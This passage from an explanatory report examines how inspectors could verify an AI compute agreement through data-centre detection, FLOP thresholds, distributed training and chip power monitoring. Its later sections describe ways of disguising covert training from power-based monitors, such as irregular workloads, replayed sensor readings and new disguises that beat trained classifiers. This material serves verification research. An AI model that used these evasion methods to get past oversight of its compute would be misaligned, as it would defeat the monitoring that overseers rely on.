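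The result for larger sites is also hard to interpret, since Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many there were. If there were 20, a program that misses one data centre in seven would have about a 5% chance of finding them all. They give no false-alarm rate either. A program that mistook only one commercial building in a thousand for a data centre would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms in the United States. Any such test also has to use known data centres, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

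Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is easier than searching a country for one. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" at present. It considers satellite images useful for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown sites, because even the largest data centres may look too generic. Cost is another obstacle for private researchers. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one picture of all of China would cost at least $140 million. A government could afford that or use its own satellites.

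Epoch AI mostly starts its searches for data centres from news, company announcements and older databases. For example, it looked for Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after the New York Times reported on them. Analysts searched images of the county for newly cleared land, then compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. Occasionally Epoch AI finds sites from images alone, as it did when it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio.

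This approach now finds more of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's list covered 15% of it in November 2025, and that share has since roughly tripled, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites and says it may be missing many under 100 megawatts, which is ten times the limit suggested by Clymer's test.

Outsiders can also misjudge the size of a data centre they have found. Epoch AI estimates power from the number and size of the cooling units, and expects to be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. A site it puts at 200 megawatts could actually use 280. That 80-megawatt difference is eight times the power of the smallest separate data centre that can be found from outside, and inspectors would have to go inside to determine the true figure.

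### Thousands of similar buildings

Inspectors who find a building with the right cooling and power supply still have to establish whether it contains AI chips. Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70% confidence in each range, that in 2023 the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and 110 to 225 above 100 megawatts. Most of these data centres served websites, banks and other ordinary customers, and only a small fraction held large numbers of AI chips.

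The figures for large sites are probably too low today. Pilz and Heim had limited data on China and on data centres that companies run for themselves, and the industry has grown since. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, most of which opened in 2024 or later, average about 160 megawatts.

Inspectors could visit every data centre above 10 megawatts if governments allowed it. If each team inspected one site a week, 26 teams could visit 1,325 sites in a year. Visiting 30,000 sites would take nearly 600 teams. Scher and Thiergart point out that some governments would object even to inspections of the 1,325 sites, because these would include data centres that run classified networks.

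Cryptocurrency mines are harder to tell apart from AI data centres than most factories are. They are buildings or stacks of containers full of specialised chips that perform calculations to earn Bitcoin and similar currencies. The US Energy Information Administration's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) identified 137 mines. The 101 whose capacity the agency could estimate needed up to 10,275 megawatts in total, an average of about 100 megawatts each. Two mines at a former aluminium smelter in Texas could each use up to 500 megawatts.

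The EIA found these mines through trade publications, company reports, news articles and miners' letters to members of Congress, not by satellite or from electricity meters. It said that mines were difficult to identify among millions of electricity customers. It planned a mandatory survey to get better data but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (April 2026) still used the EIA's map from January 2024, which shows only 52 mines.

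The US government therefore lacks a complete public map of sites that can each use as much power as 100,000 AI chips, although many of the owners were not hiding their sites. This is weak evidence about what a determined search could achieve, because utilities know how much electricity they deliver to each customer and the government could have required them to report it.

China's experience is closer to what an AI agreement would involve, because China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021. Many miners left the country, but some reportedly carried on illegally. An index cited by the Congressional Research Service still placed 21% of the major Bitcoin mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power, in China in December 2021. The ban was then only months old, and miners can work at small sites that need no fast links to one another. Still, the Chinese government had apparently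 not found them all, even though it had extensive control over its territory and more access than foreign inspectors would have.

### Searching by power, heat and exhaust

Electricity records could help distinguish data centres from offices and shops, which use much less power at night. A 10-megawatt data centre's steady demand would be obvious to the utility, but chip fabs, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A one-megawatt data centre's demand would resemble that of a cold store or telephone exchange. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state breaking an agreement could block.

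Thermal satellites can observe a building without its operator's cooperation. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can distinguish details 3.5 metres across. SatVu has mapped the heat from a cryptocurrency mine in Texas at that resolution, DataCentreNews UK reported. A building of 2,000 square metres would cover about 160 pixels in such an image, while a shipping container would cover two or three. A warm roof can show that a building is in use, but not whether the heat comes from AI chips, mining chips or equipment unrelated to computing.

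Some data centres generate their own electricity from natural gas, and the exhaust contains nitrogen oxides. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, measured this pollution near Memphis, where a gas plant supplies Colossus 2, then the largest working data centre in the United States, with about 770,000 chips and a power demand of nearly 1,000 megawatts. They used a NASA instrument that measures air pollution every hour over areas of 2 by 4.5 kilometres. To pick out the plume, they rotated two weeks of images so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged them.

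The plume first appeared in December 2025, at an estimated 530 kilograms an hour, and averaged 870 after February 2026. It was detectable only because most of the turbines on site lacked pollution controls. The plant had a permit for 41 turbines with controls, which together would have emitted about 47 kilograms an hour. Gauld and colleagues write that their method could not have detected that amount.

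Gauld and colleagues put emissions from the uncontrolled turbines at 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour, so a smaller site with 10 megawatts of them would emit roughly 9 kilograms an hour. The random error in a single two-week measurement is over 200 kilograms an hour, so even a data centre with 100 megawatts of uncontrolled turbines would probably go unnoticed.

Other sensors have to be much closer. Instruments that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions could help confirm a suspicion about one building, as Habib's magnetic sensors could at a centrifuge plant, but inspectors could not search a country with them. Internet traffic is also weak evidence of a data centre, because the chips exchange most of their data inside the building during training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect only modest, intermittent traffic outside.

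### When the owner is hiding it

All these limits apply to data centres whose owners made no effort to hide them. Where owners do try to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The only upper limit they give for the size of a hidden site is the total number of chips with no traceable owner, which they guess is about a million.

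Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding the largest sites. Their draft treaty notes that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and usually has a distinctive heat signature. But it suggests that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use similar amounts of power. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to help most when inspectors can then visit suspect sites, and think that well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concluded that the construction and maintenance of seabed data centres would be easier to notice than their operation.

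Several methods together should find more data centres than any one alone. Suppose satellites miss 30% of the data centres of a certain size and electricity records also miss 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 9% escape both. But a state hiding a data centre would try to defeat both methods, so the true share would probably be higher.

None of the published estimates for hidden sites comes from an experiment. Governments could test them by having one team set up a disguised data centre and another search for it, then repeating the exercise at different sizes. Without such trials, the range of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents is an informed judgement, which Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge is very uncertain.

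The largest gap in the open evidence is how small a data centre intelligence agencies could find. Agencies do not publish this and may not know it, since they cannot count the sites they have missed. They can intercept communications and recruit informants, and their satellites may be better than commercial ones. Western agencies knew about Fordow before Iran declared it. Clymer's test shows roughly what one researcher could do with satellite images, and a well-funded agency could probably find some smaller sites.

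Agencies would depend more on informants to find data centres that are too small to detect from their cooling and power. But a smaller data centre also needs fewer people to build and run it, so fewer people could report it.

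## How large a training run fits below the detection limit

Analysts can probably find an undisguised data centre from outside if it uses about 10 megawatts or more, but an agreement on AI would set its limits in FLOP. Comparing the two requires estimating how much training the chips in a 10-megawatt data centre could do.

### From chips to FLOP

The size of a training run is the product of four numbers:

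total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, meaning it reaches 40% of that peak in practice, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). In that time, a developer needs about 320 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, 3,200 to reach 10²⁵ and 32,000 to reach 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips, roughly what 10 megawatts can run, reach 3 × 10²⁵.

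Training time is the easiest of these numbers for a violator to change. Ten thousand chips pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and reach 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. Companies avoid very long runs because a competitor who starts later with newer chips and better methods may finish first. A government has less reason to hurry if it is breaking an agreement that its rivals are keeping, although every extra month gives informants more time to come forward.

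Utilisation varies too. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that the open research project Marin began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for any one token, and only those count in the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), puts the total at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system with 72 chips each. Each chip would then average about 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, hardly more than the H100 in the example, although the GB200 chip's peak speed is about two and a half times as high. Marin's utilisation would be below 20%.

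Other assumptions give higher figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, estimates in its commentary that 16 H100s could do 10²² FLOP in about a week. Each chip would have to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which an H100 could manage at 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The chip numbers above could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or three either way. This matters little for the comparison, because the proposed limits differ from one another by factors of ten or more.

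### Limits in law and in treaty proposals

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this figure to 10²⁶, the threshold already used in California's SB 53 and in New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027. None of these laws forbids a large run. They also rely on developers to report their own compute, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check.

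Proposals for international agreements go further and would ban runs above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds from four of them. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10²². *Building the Pause Button*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, puts the ban at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would both start licensing or registration at 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists further proposals, with thresholds as low as 10²¹ (Miotti and Wasil).

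| Threshold in FLOP | Who uses it | H100s needed for 90 days | Power at 1 kW each | Time for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil (regulation) | Fewer than 1 | 0.3 kW | 4 minutes |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues (monitoring) | 3 | 3 kW | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues (ban) | 320 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban); EU (extra duties); Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (licence or registration) | 3,200 | 3 MW | 1 month |
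| 10²⁶ | California, New York (extra duties) | 32,000 | 32 MW | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (ban) | 320,000 | 320 MW | 8 years |

A 90-day training run that reaches the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about a thirtieth of the power at which satellites start to find data centres reliably. A 90-day run of 10²⁵ uses about a third of that power. A run of 10²⁶ would need a visible site to finish in 90 days, but 8,000 chips could finish it in a year on 8 megawatts, which is below the level satellites detect reliably. Only the 10²⁷ limit is clearly above what an undisguised site could do before someone noticed its cooling equipment.

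Inspectors would have to enforce the lower limits by accounting for the chips, because they could not do it by looking for buildings. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their treaty would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one unregistered cluster of that size would pose little threat to the ban. Twenty such clusters working together could reach that total in 90 days.

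The treaty sets a separate, stricter limit on further training of an existing model. Koopmanschap and Barten give it as 10²³ FLOP, which 32 H100s can perform in 90 days.

Two of the proposals also limit speed. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Miotti and colleagues set the ceiling at 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at 10²⁰, the peak speed of 100,000. A speed limit is easier to check from outside than a limit on total computation, because a site's power use depends on how fast it calculates, not on how long it has been running. A site at the lower ceiling would use almost exactly 10 megawatts. But Miotti and colleagues would require a licence starting at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the peak speed of 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container.

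### Where real models fall

Developers of leading models seldom publish their training compute, so most of the figures below are outside estimates. The figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is derived from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which called the model's training run the largest so far.

| Model | Estimated training compute in FLOP | H100s needed for 90 days | Time for 10,000 H100s |
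|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B (2026, planned) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 870 | 8 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 12 days |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 | 2 months |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 4 years |

A hidden site at the limit of satellite detection could thus repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors in early 2025, in less than two weeks. It could not repeat Grok 4's training in any useful time. The leading developers' largest runs have probably grown since. If they kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, they would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within a year of Grok 4, above even the highest threshold proposed for a ban.

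Inspectors can learn most from the case of Marin, a project with ten full-time staff. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Jensen Huang and his wife donated the compute, and pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. Epoch AI calculates that 10 gigawatts would support about 51,000 GB200 racks. That is roughly 200 kilowatts per rack, so Marin's 11 racks need about 2 megawatts. A ten-person team could therefore plan a run 2.7 times over the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty using a fifth of the minimum power that satellites can reliably detect. Marin's code, data and progress were published as the project went along, but if the team had kept the run secret, its cooling and electricity use would have done little to reveal it.

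### More calculation from the same heat

Because newer chips do more with the same power, the amount of training that fits below the detection limit grows every year. If performance per watt keeps improving by the 1.6 times a year that Scher and Thiergart estimated, a 10-megawatt site equipped in 2028 would hold about 26,000 H100-equivalents, and one equipped in 2031 would hold about 105,000. The 2031 site could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. In a year it could do 1.3 × 10²⁷, which exceeds every limit in the table. By then, inspectors would have to find sites smaller than 8 megawatts to keep a year-long run below 10²⁷ FLOP.

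A violator benefits from gains in chip efficiency only if it can get the newer chips. If inspectors tracked all new production, a government with a secret stockpile would be limited to the efficiency of the chips it had when the agreement began. Efficiency gains therefore do the most harm before an agreement takes effect, because each year of delay lets states stockpile chips that need less power for the same work.

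### Training in several places at once

Inspectors could not assume that a run on 32,000 chips would be in one place, although developers prefer to keep chips together because the chips exchange a great deal of data. In data parallelism, the most common way of dividing the work between sites, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the text. At every step, each site calculates how much every weight should change, and the sites average these changes before any of them continues. For a model with 70 billion weights, each set of changes takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a run has many thousands of steps.

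Dividing a training run among distant sites slows it only slightly if the owner can afford dedicated cables. Epoch AI analysed a 10-gigawatt run divided among 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each step would take about five seconds of calculation, plus less than a quarter of a second to exchange results between sites, including 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

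Parts of this are already in use. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres 1,000 km apart. But Epoch AI's design is a paper study for a company working in the open. A secret project could not dig thousands of kilometres of trenches unnoticed, though a government might already control suitable cables.

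*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training, by large companies with several data centres, from training by communities of volunteers over the internet. The volunteers' connections are much slower. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model with 671 billion weights would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, if the computers exchanged every change to the weights at every step.

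Researchers have found two main ways to reduce the traffic. The first is for sites to exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the overall change in its weights. The second is to send less data each time, by rounding the numbers or leaving out the smaller changes.

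In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to train a model with 72 billion weights. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes. Its software then uploaded the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the weights, each rounded to two bits, and saved what it had left out to send later. This compressed each exchange by a factor of 146. Because exchanges took place only every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of about 4,400.

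### The largest runs over the internet

The exchange in Covenant-72B took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time calculating. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, managed 82%.

| Run | Weights | Chips at one time | Total FLOP | Time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 160 B200s | 5 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
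| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ | 82% |

Covenant-72B used about half the compute that Scher and colleagues would ban. At least 70 participants contributed to the run, no more than 20 at a time, and none needed approval to join. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests. Because the two models learned from different data, the scores show that the method works at this size but not precisely how much performance it loses.

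Besides the time spent waiting, sites lose efficiency because their copies of the model diverge while they train separately. Averaging the copies is less effective than training together at every step. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 20 sites would need 1.8 times the compute of a single-site run, and 10,000 sites would need six times. The 10,000-site estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and newer methods may lose less.

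In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reported that the company Macrocosmos took a different approach, cutting the model into 16 slices so that each participant needed only a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. During training the system ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one building, and it stopped for 18% of the time to combine results. This two-day demonstration shows that small owners can take part in training a large model, but it trained on very little text and used less than a thousandth of the compute that would break the 10²⁴ ban.

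Slicing the model also lets developers use hardware that a registry of AI chips would leave out. Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion weights over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer graphics processors of the kind used for video games. If each did a sixth of the work of an H100, about 2,000 would match the 320 H100s that reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, before any loss from slow connections. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice an attempt to pool large numbers of consumer processors. This seems likely if a project recruits strangers, but less likely if a government buys the processors itself.

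In December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading developers' runs. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips. It looked at the largest comparable networks. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The world's Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money would buy enough AI computing for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

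From these examples, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but would probably not reach the frontier this decade. Even a run 30 times the size of Covenant-72B would use 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than two of the proposed bans would allow.

### What a violator gains and risks by splitting up

A government would not have to recruit volunteers or check their work, and it could give each site far more chips. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 each, the size they think a state could probably hide. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, which the kind of reactor that powers naval ships could supply. Together, the 20 sites could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

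Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could easily afford to split a training run across sites even if this made the run 30% more expensive. The 30% is illustrative, and Epoch AI's rule would give 80% for sites with slow connections. Neither increase would be likely to stop a government that badly wanted the model. The lost efficiency would not help inspectors with a FLOP limit either, because the wasted operations count towards the total like any others.

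The main argument against splitting a training run to avoid detection is that 20 sites are harder to hide than one. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a single site with 100,000 chips. If sites are found or missed independently, splitting the run across 20 sites lowers the chance of discovery only if each small site has less than an 11% chance of being found. At 5% each, inspectors would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and its cables, suppliers and staff could lead them to the rest. At 1% each, the chance of finding at least one falls to 18%. Nobody can say which of these figures is realistic without trials on disguised sites.

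More sites also need more people, although perhaps not many more. Hall wrote that Marin's software recovers from hardware failures by itself and that the team had not set up an alarm system for the staff on call. Automatic recovery reduces the number of researchers who have to know about a run. Each building would still need electricians, guards and technicians. Marin's ten staff did not include employees of CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied the chips.

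Splitting a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. The 100,000 H100s would be missing from a registry whether they were in one building or 20, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. But the registry would have to be very complete, because if the world has about 37 million H100-equivalents, 100,000 is only 0.3% of them. The 32,000 needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days are 0.09%, close to one significant quantity of plutonium as a share of Rokkasho's planned yearly output. The 320 needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time are about 0.001%.

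### Why compute has no significant quantity

Physics keeps the dispute over the significant quantity of fissile material fairly narrow. For plutonium, the IAEA's 8 kg and its critics' 1 kg differ by a factor of eight. The thresholds proposed for AI range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a million, partly because some trigger a ban and others only regulation. But even proposals that share an author can differ widely, as an earlier one by Miotti and Wasil would regulate models from 10²¹ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote, requires a licence only from 10²⁵.

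Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. This is reasonable under uncertainty if one shares their view of the danger, but it makes the inspectors' work much harder. With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would be looking for hundreds of thousands of chips, and with a limit of 10²⁴, a few hundred. If negotiators chose the higher limit because it is easier to verify, they might permit the models they wanted to prevent.

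The amount of computation is also harder to define than an amount of plutonium. An inspector can weigh a piece of plutonium without knowing where it came from. Under the counting rule in *Keep the Future Human*, a model's total includes any later fine-tuning, as well as the training of a larger model that generated its training data. To tell whether a model is over the limit, an inspector would need a record of calculations that may have been done years earlier in another company's data centre.

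## Verifying what a chip is computing

Unlike a speck of enriched uranium, an AI chip keeps no trace of how its owner used it. Inspectors have to determine what it is computing while it runs, mainly from its electricity use, or later from records. Both methods require access to the data centre, so neither works at an undeclared site.

### Why training has a rhythm

In a training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together. They calculate how the weights should change, exchange results, update the weights and start again. They use less power during the exchange because their processors are partly idle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives typical figures from published studies: a cycle takes about a second, calculation fills 55% to 80% of it, and power drops by about 30% for the rest. Because the chips wait for one another, the whole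 building's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

During inference, a chip first processes the whole request at once, in a short burst of intense calculation. It then produces the answer one token at a time and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. A server handles many requests together and starts new ones as others finish, so its workload changes at every step and its power use has no regular pattern. But when a company runs a model over millions of stored documents, the chips repeat the same operation, and their power use may look much like that of training.

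### Readings from a single chip

Measurements taken right beside the chip give the clearest signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. At 10 million readings a second, they made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models in training and inference, and of 25 other tasks. A program trained on some of the recordings sorted the rest into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it. The weight update was easiest to recognise because it causes a brief, deep dip in power. Accuracy changed little with 256 times fewer readings, so a cheaper instrument might be enough.

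Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested whether a program that had learned from any three of the disguises would catch the remaining one. It caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception was a small kind of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, mixed with ordinary inference. The program caught 48% to 88% of those recordings, and adding a rule to check for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. All the recordings came from one chip, and each undisguised recording contained a single task on a loop, which is simpler than the mixture of work in a real data centre.

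Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training using the chip's own sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and six other quantities once a second. In about 1,400 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the program to recognise them. In the last round, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the program worked. The program then recognised all training under disguises it had learned from, but only 43% to 87% under new ones. Inspectors would therefore want to keep their program secret and update it often, but they could never be sure that it had learned every disguise.

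Runs on several chips at once were harder to hide, and the program detected at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but no test used more than eight.

An accuracy of 98% still allows many false alarms. The program misclassified about 3% of other work as training, so in a data centre with 10,000 chips that never trained anything, it would wrongly flag about 300 at any moment. A large training run would stand out from these errors because it would set off thousands of alarms at once, but a run on 100 chips might not stand out.

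The sensor readings also pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could replace them with old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if the hardware prevents this. Inspectors could avoid the problem by using their own probes, but they would have to install and guard one at every chip they wanted to monitor.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

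*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a stricter check, also tested on one H200. Inspectors record the current while the chip does the work its owner has declared, and any later current that looks different sets off an alarm. They don't need examples of training to set up the check. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds.

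It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate at a busy site could be much higher or lower, because the chip was active for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Calculations unrelated to AI kept the alarm on almost continuously, so owners would have to declare all their work. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers may not know what those customers are running. Kimpson tested only one model, which had 168 million weights. Marin's has about 3,000 times as many.

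The recordings are the weakest part of the method. If the chip was secretly training while inspectors recorded it, the check can later miss training without any sign of failure. Kimpson compares this to a problem in verifying nuclear warheads, where inspectors may compare each warhead with a template but must first establish that the template is genuine. Inspectors would have to control what the chip does during the recording and repeat the recording over several days. In a small test, a check based on a few minutes of one day's work wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

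### Following the rhythm at the building's meter

Kimpson and colleagues examined whether inspectors could detect training with only one meter on a building's power supply. The main difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheated processor or a congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted line tracking, which sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes.

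The program cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and divides each strength by the median for that frame. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that has the highest score:

score = (sum of ln(strength ÷ median) − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36

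Suppose the rhythm of a training run is 20 times as strong as the median in every frame. Each frame adds ln 20, or about 3 points, so a steady rhythm averages a score of about 3. If the rhythm shifts by one frequency step between consecutive frames, a penalty of almost a point per frame lowers the score to about 2. Inference also produces strong frequencies, but they change so much between frames that the penalties for following them cancel most of the points. One simulated example of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91, which only 1% of simulated traces without a large training run exceeded.

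At that alarm level, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much the rhythm drifted. The fixed-frequency test detected 98% of steady rhythms but only 23% of those that drifted moderately. The meter would need to take just two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Power records from large data centres are proprietary, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated all of these data with a mathematical model. They based the training part of the model on published measurements, but they devised the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real servers. A real building may contain regular loads that the model lacks. For example, the power controls of an actual A100 chip produced a slow, regular fluctuation. Batteries that smooth a data centre's demand to protect the grid could also flatten the signal before it reaches the meter,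 and inspectors would then have to measure closer to the chips.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to disguise training. Only one, making the work very irregular, hid a large share of the training from the tracker. The strongest form of this disguise hid 73% of five-minute windows. But weak evidence accumulates over many windows, and after a day the method had flagged 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Almost all of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the inspectors watched.

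Irregular work makes learning less efficient. In an experiment with a real model of 30 million weights, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more, and in the simulations the tracker detected every run that used it within six hours. Even with the extra 93%, 10,000 H100s would achieve as much in 90 days as an ordinary run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

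### How much hidden work the energy allows

To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors also need to know the most that the chips could have calculated. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether inspectors could work this out from total energy use. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. On A100 chips, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule each, and 8-bit operations used as little as 0.51 trillionths.

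Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of a chip's 16-bit capacity. Inspectors have to allow for the highest energy use per operation, but the owner may have achieved the lowest. The difference is 1.09 trillionths of a joule per declared operation, enough for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 trillionths each. The hidden work could therefore amount to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 90% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 26%, for a total of 116%. This fits in the remaining 58% of capacity because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

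Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but in a test Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity without changing the total energy. The limit falls to 34% if inspectors re-run the declared work, measure its energy use themselves, and know the clock speed of the owner's chips, which no available method can reliably establish. With further assumptions about the kind of work an owner would hide, the limit falls to 5.9%. If that figure also applied to H100s, a site with 10,000 of them could still hide up to 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, over four times the lowest threshold proposed for a ban.

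### Recording the work and running it again

Records can be much more specific than power readings. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses at random moments and copies the model weights in the chip's memory. The firmware then calculates a hash of the copy, a short number that would almost certainly be different if even one bit of the copy changed, and stores the hash where the chip's owner cannot alter it. The owner keeps the copy and a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.

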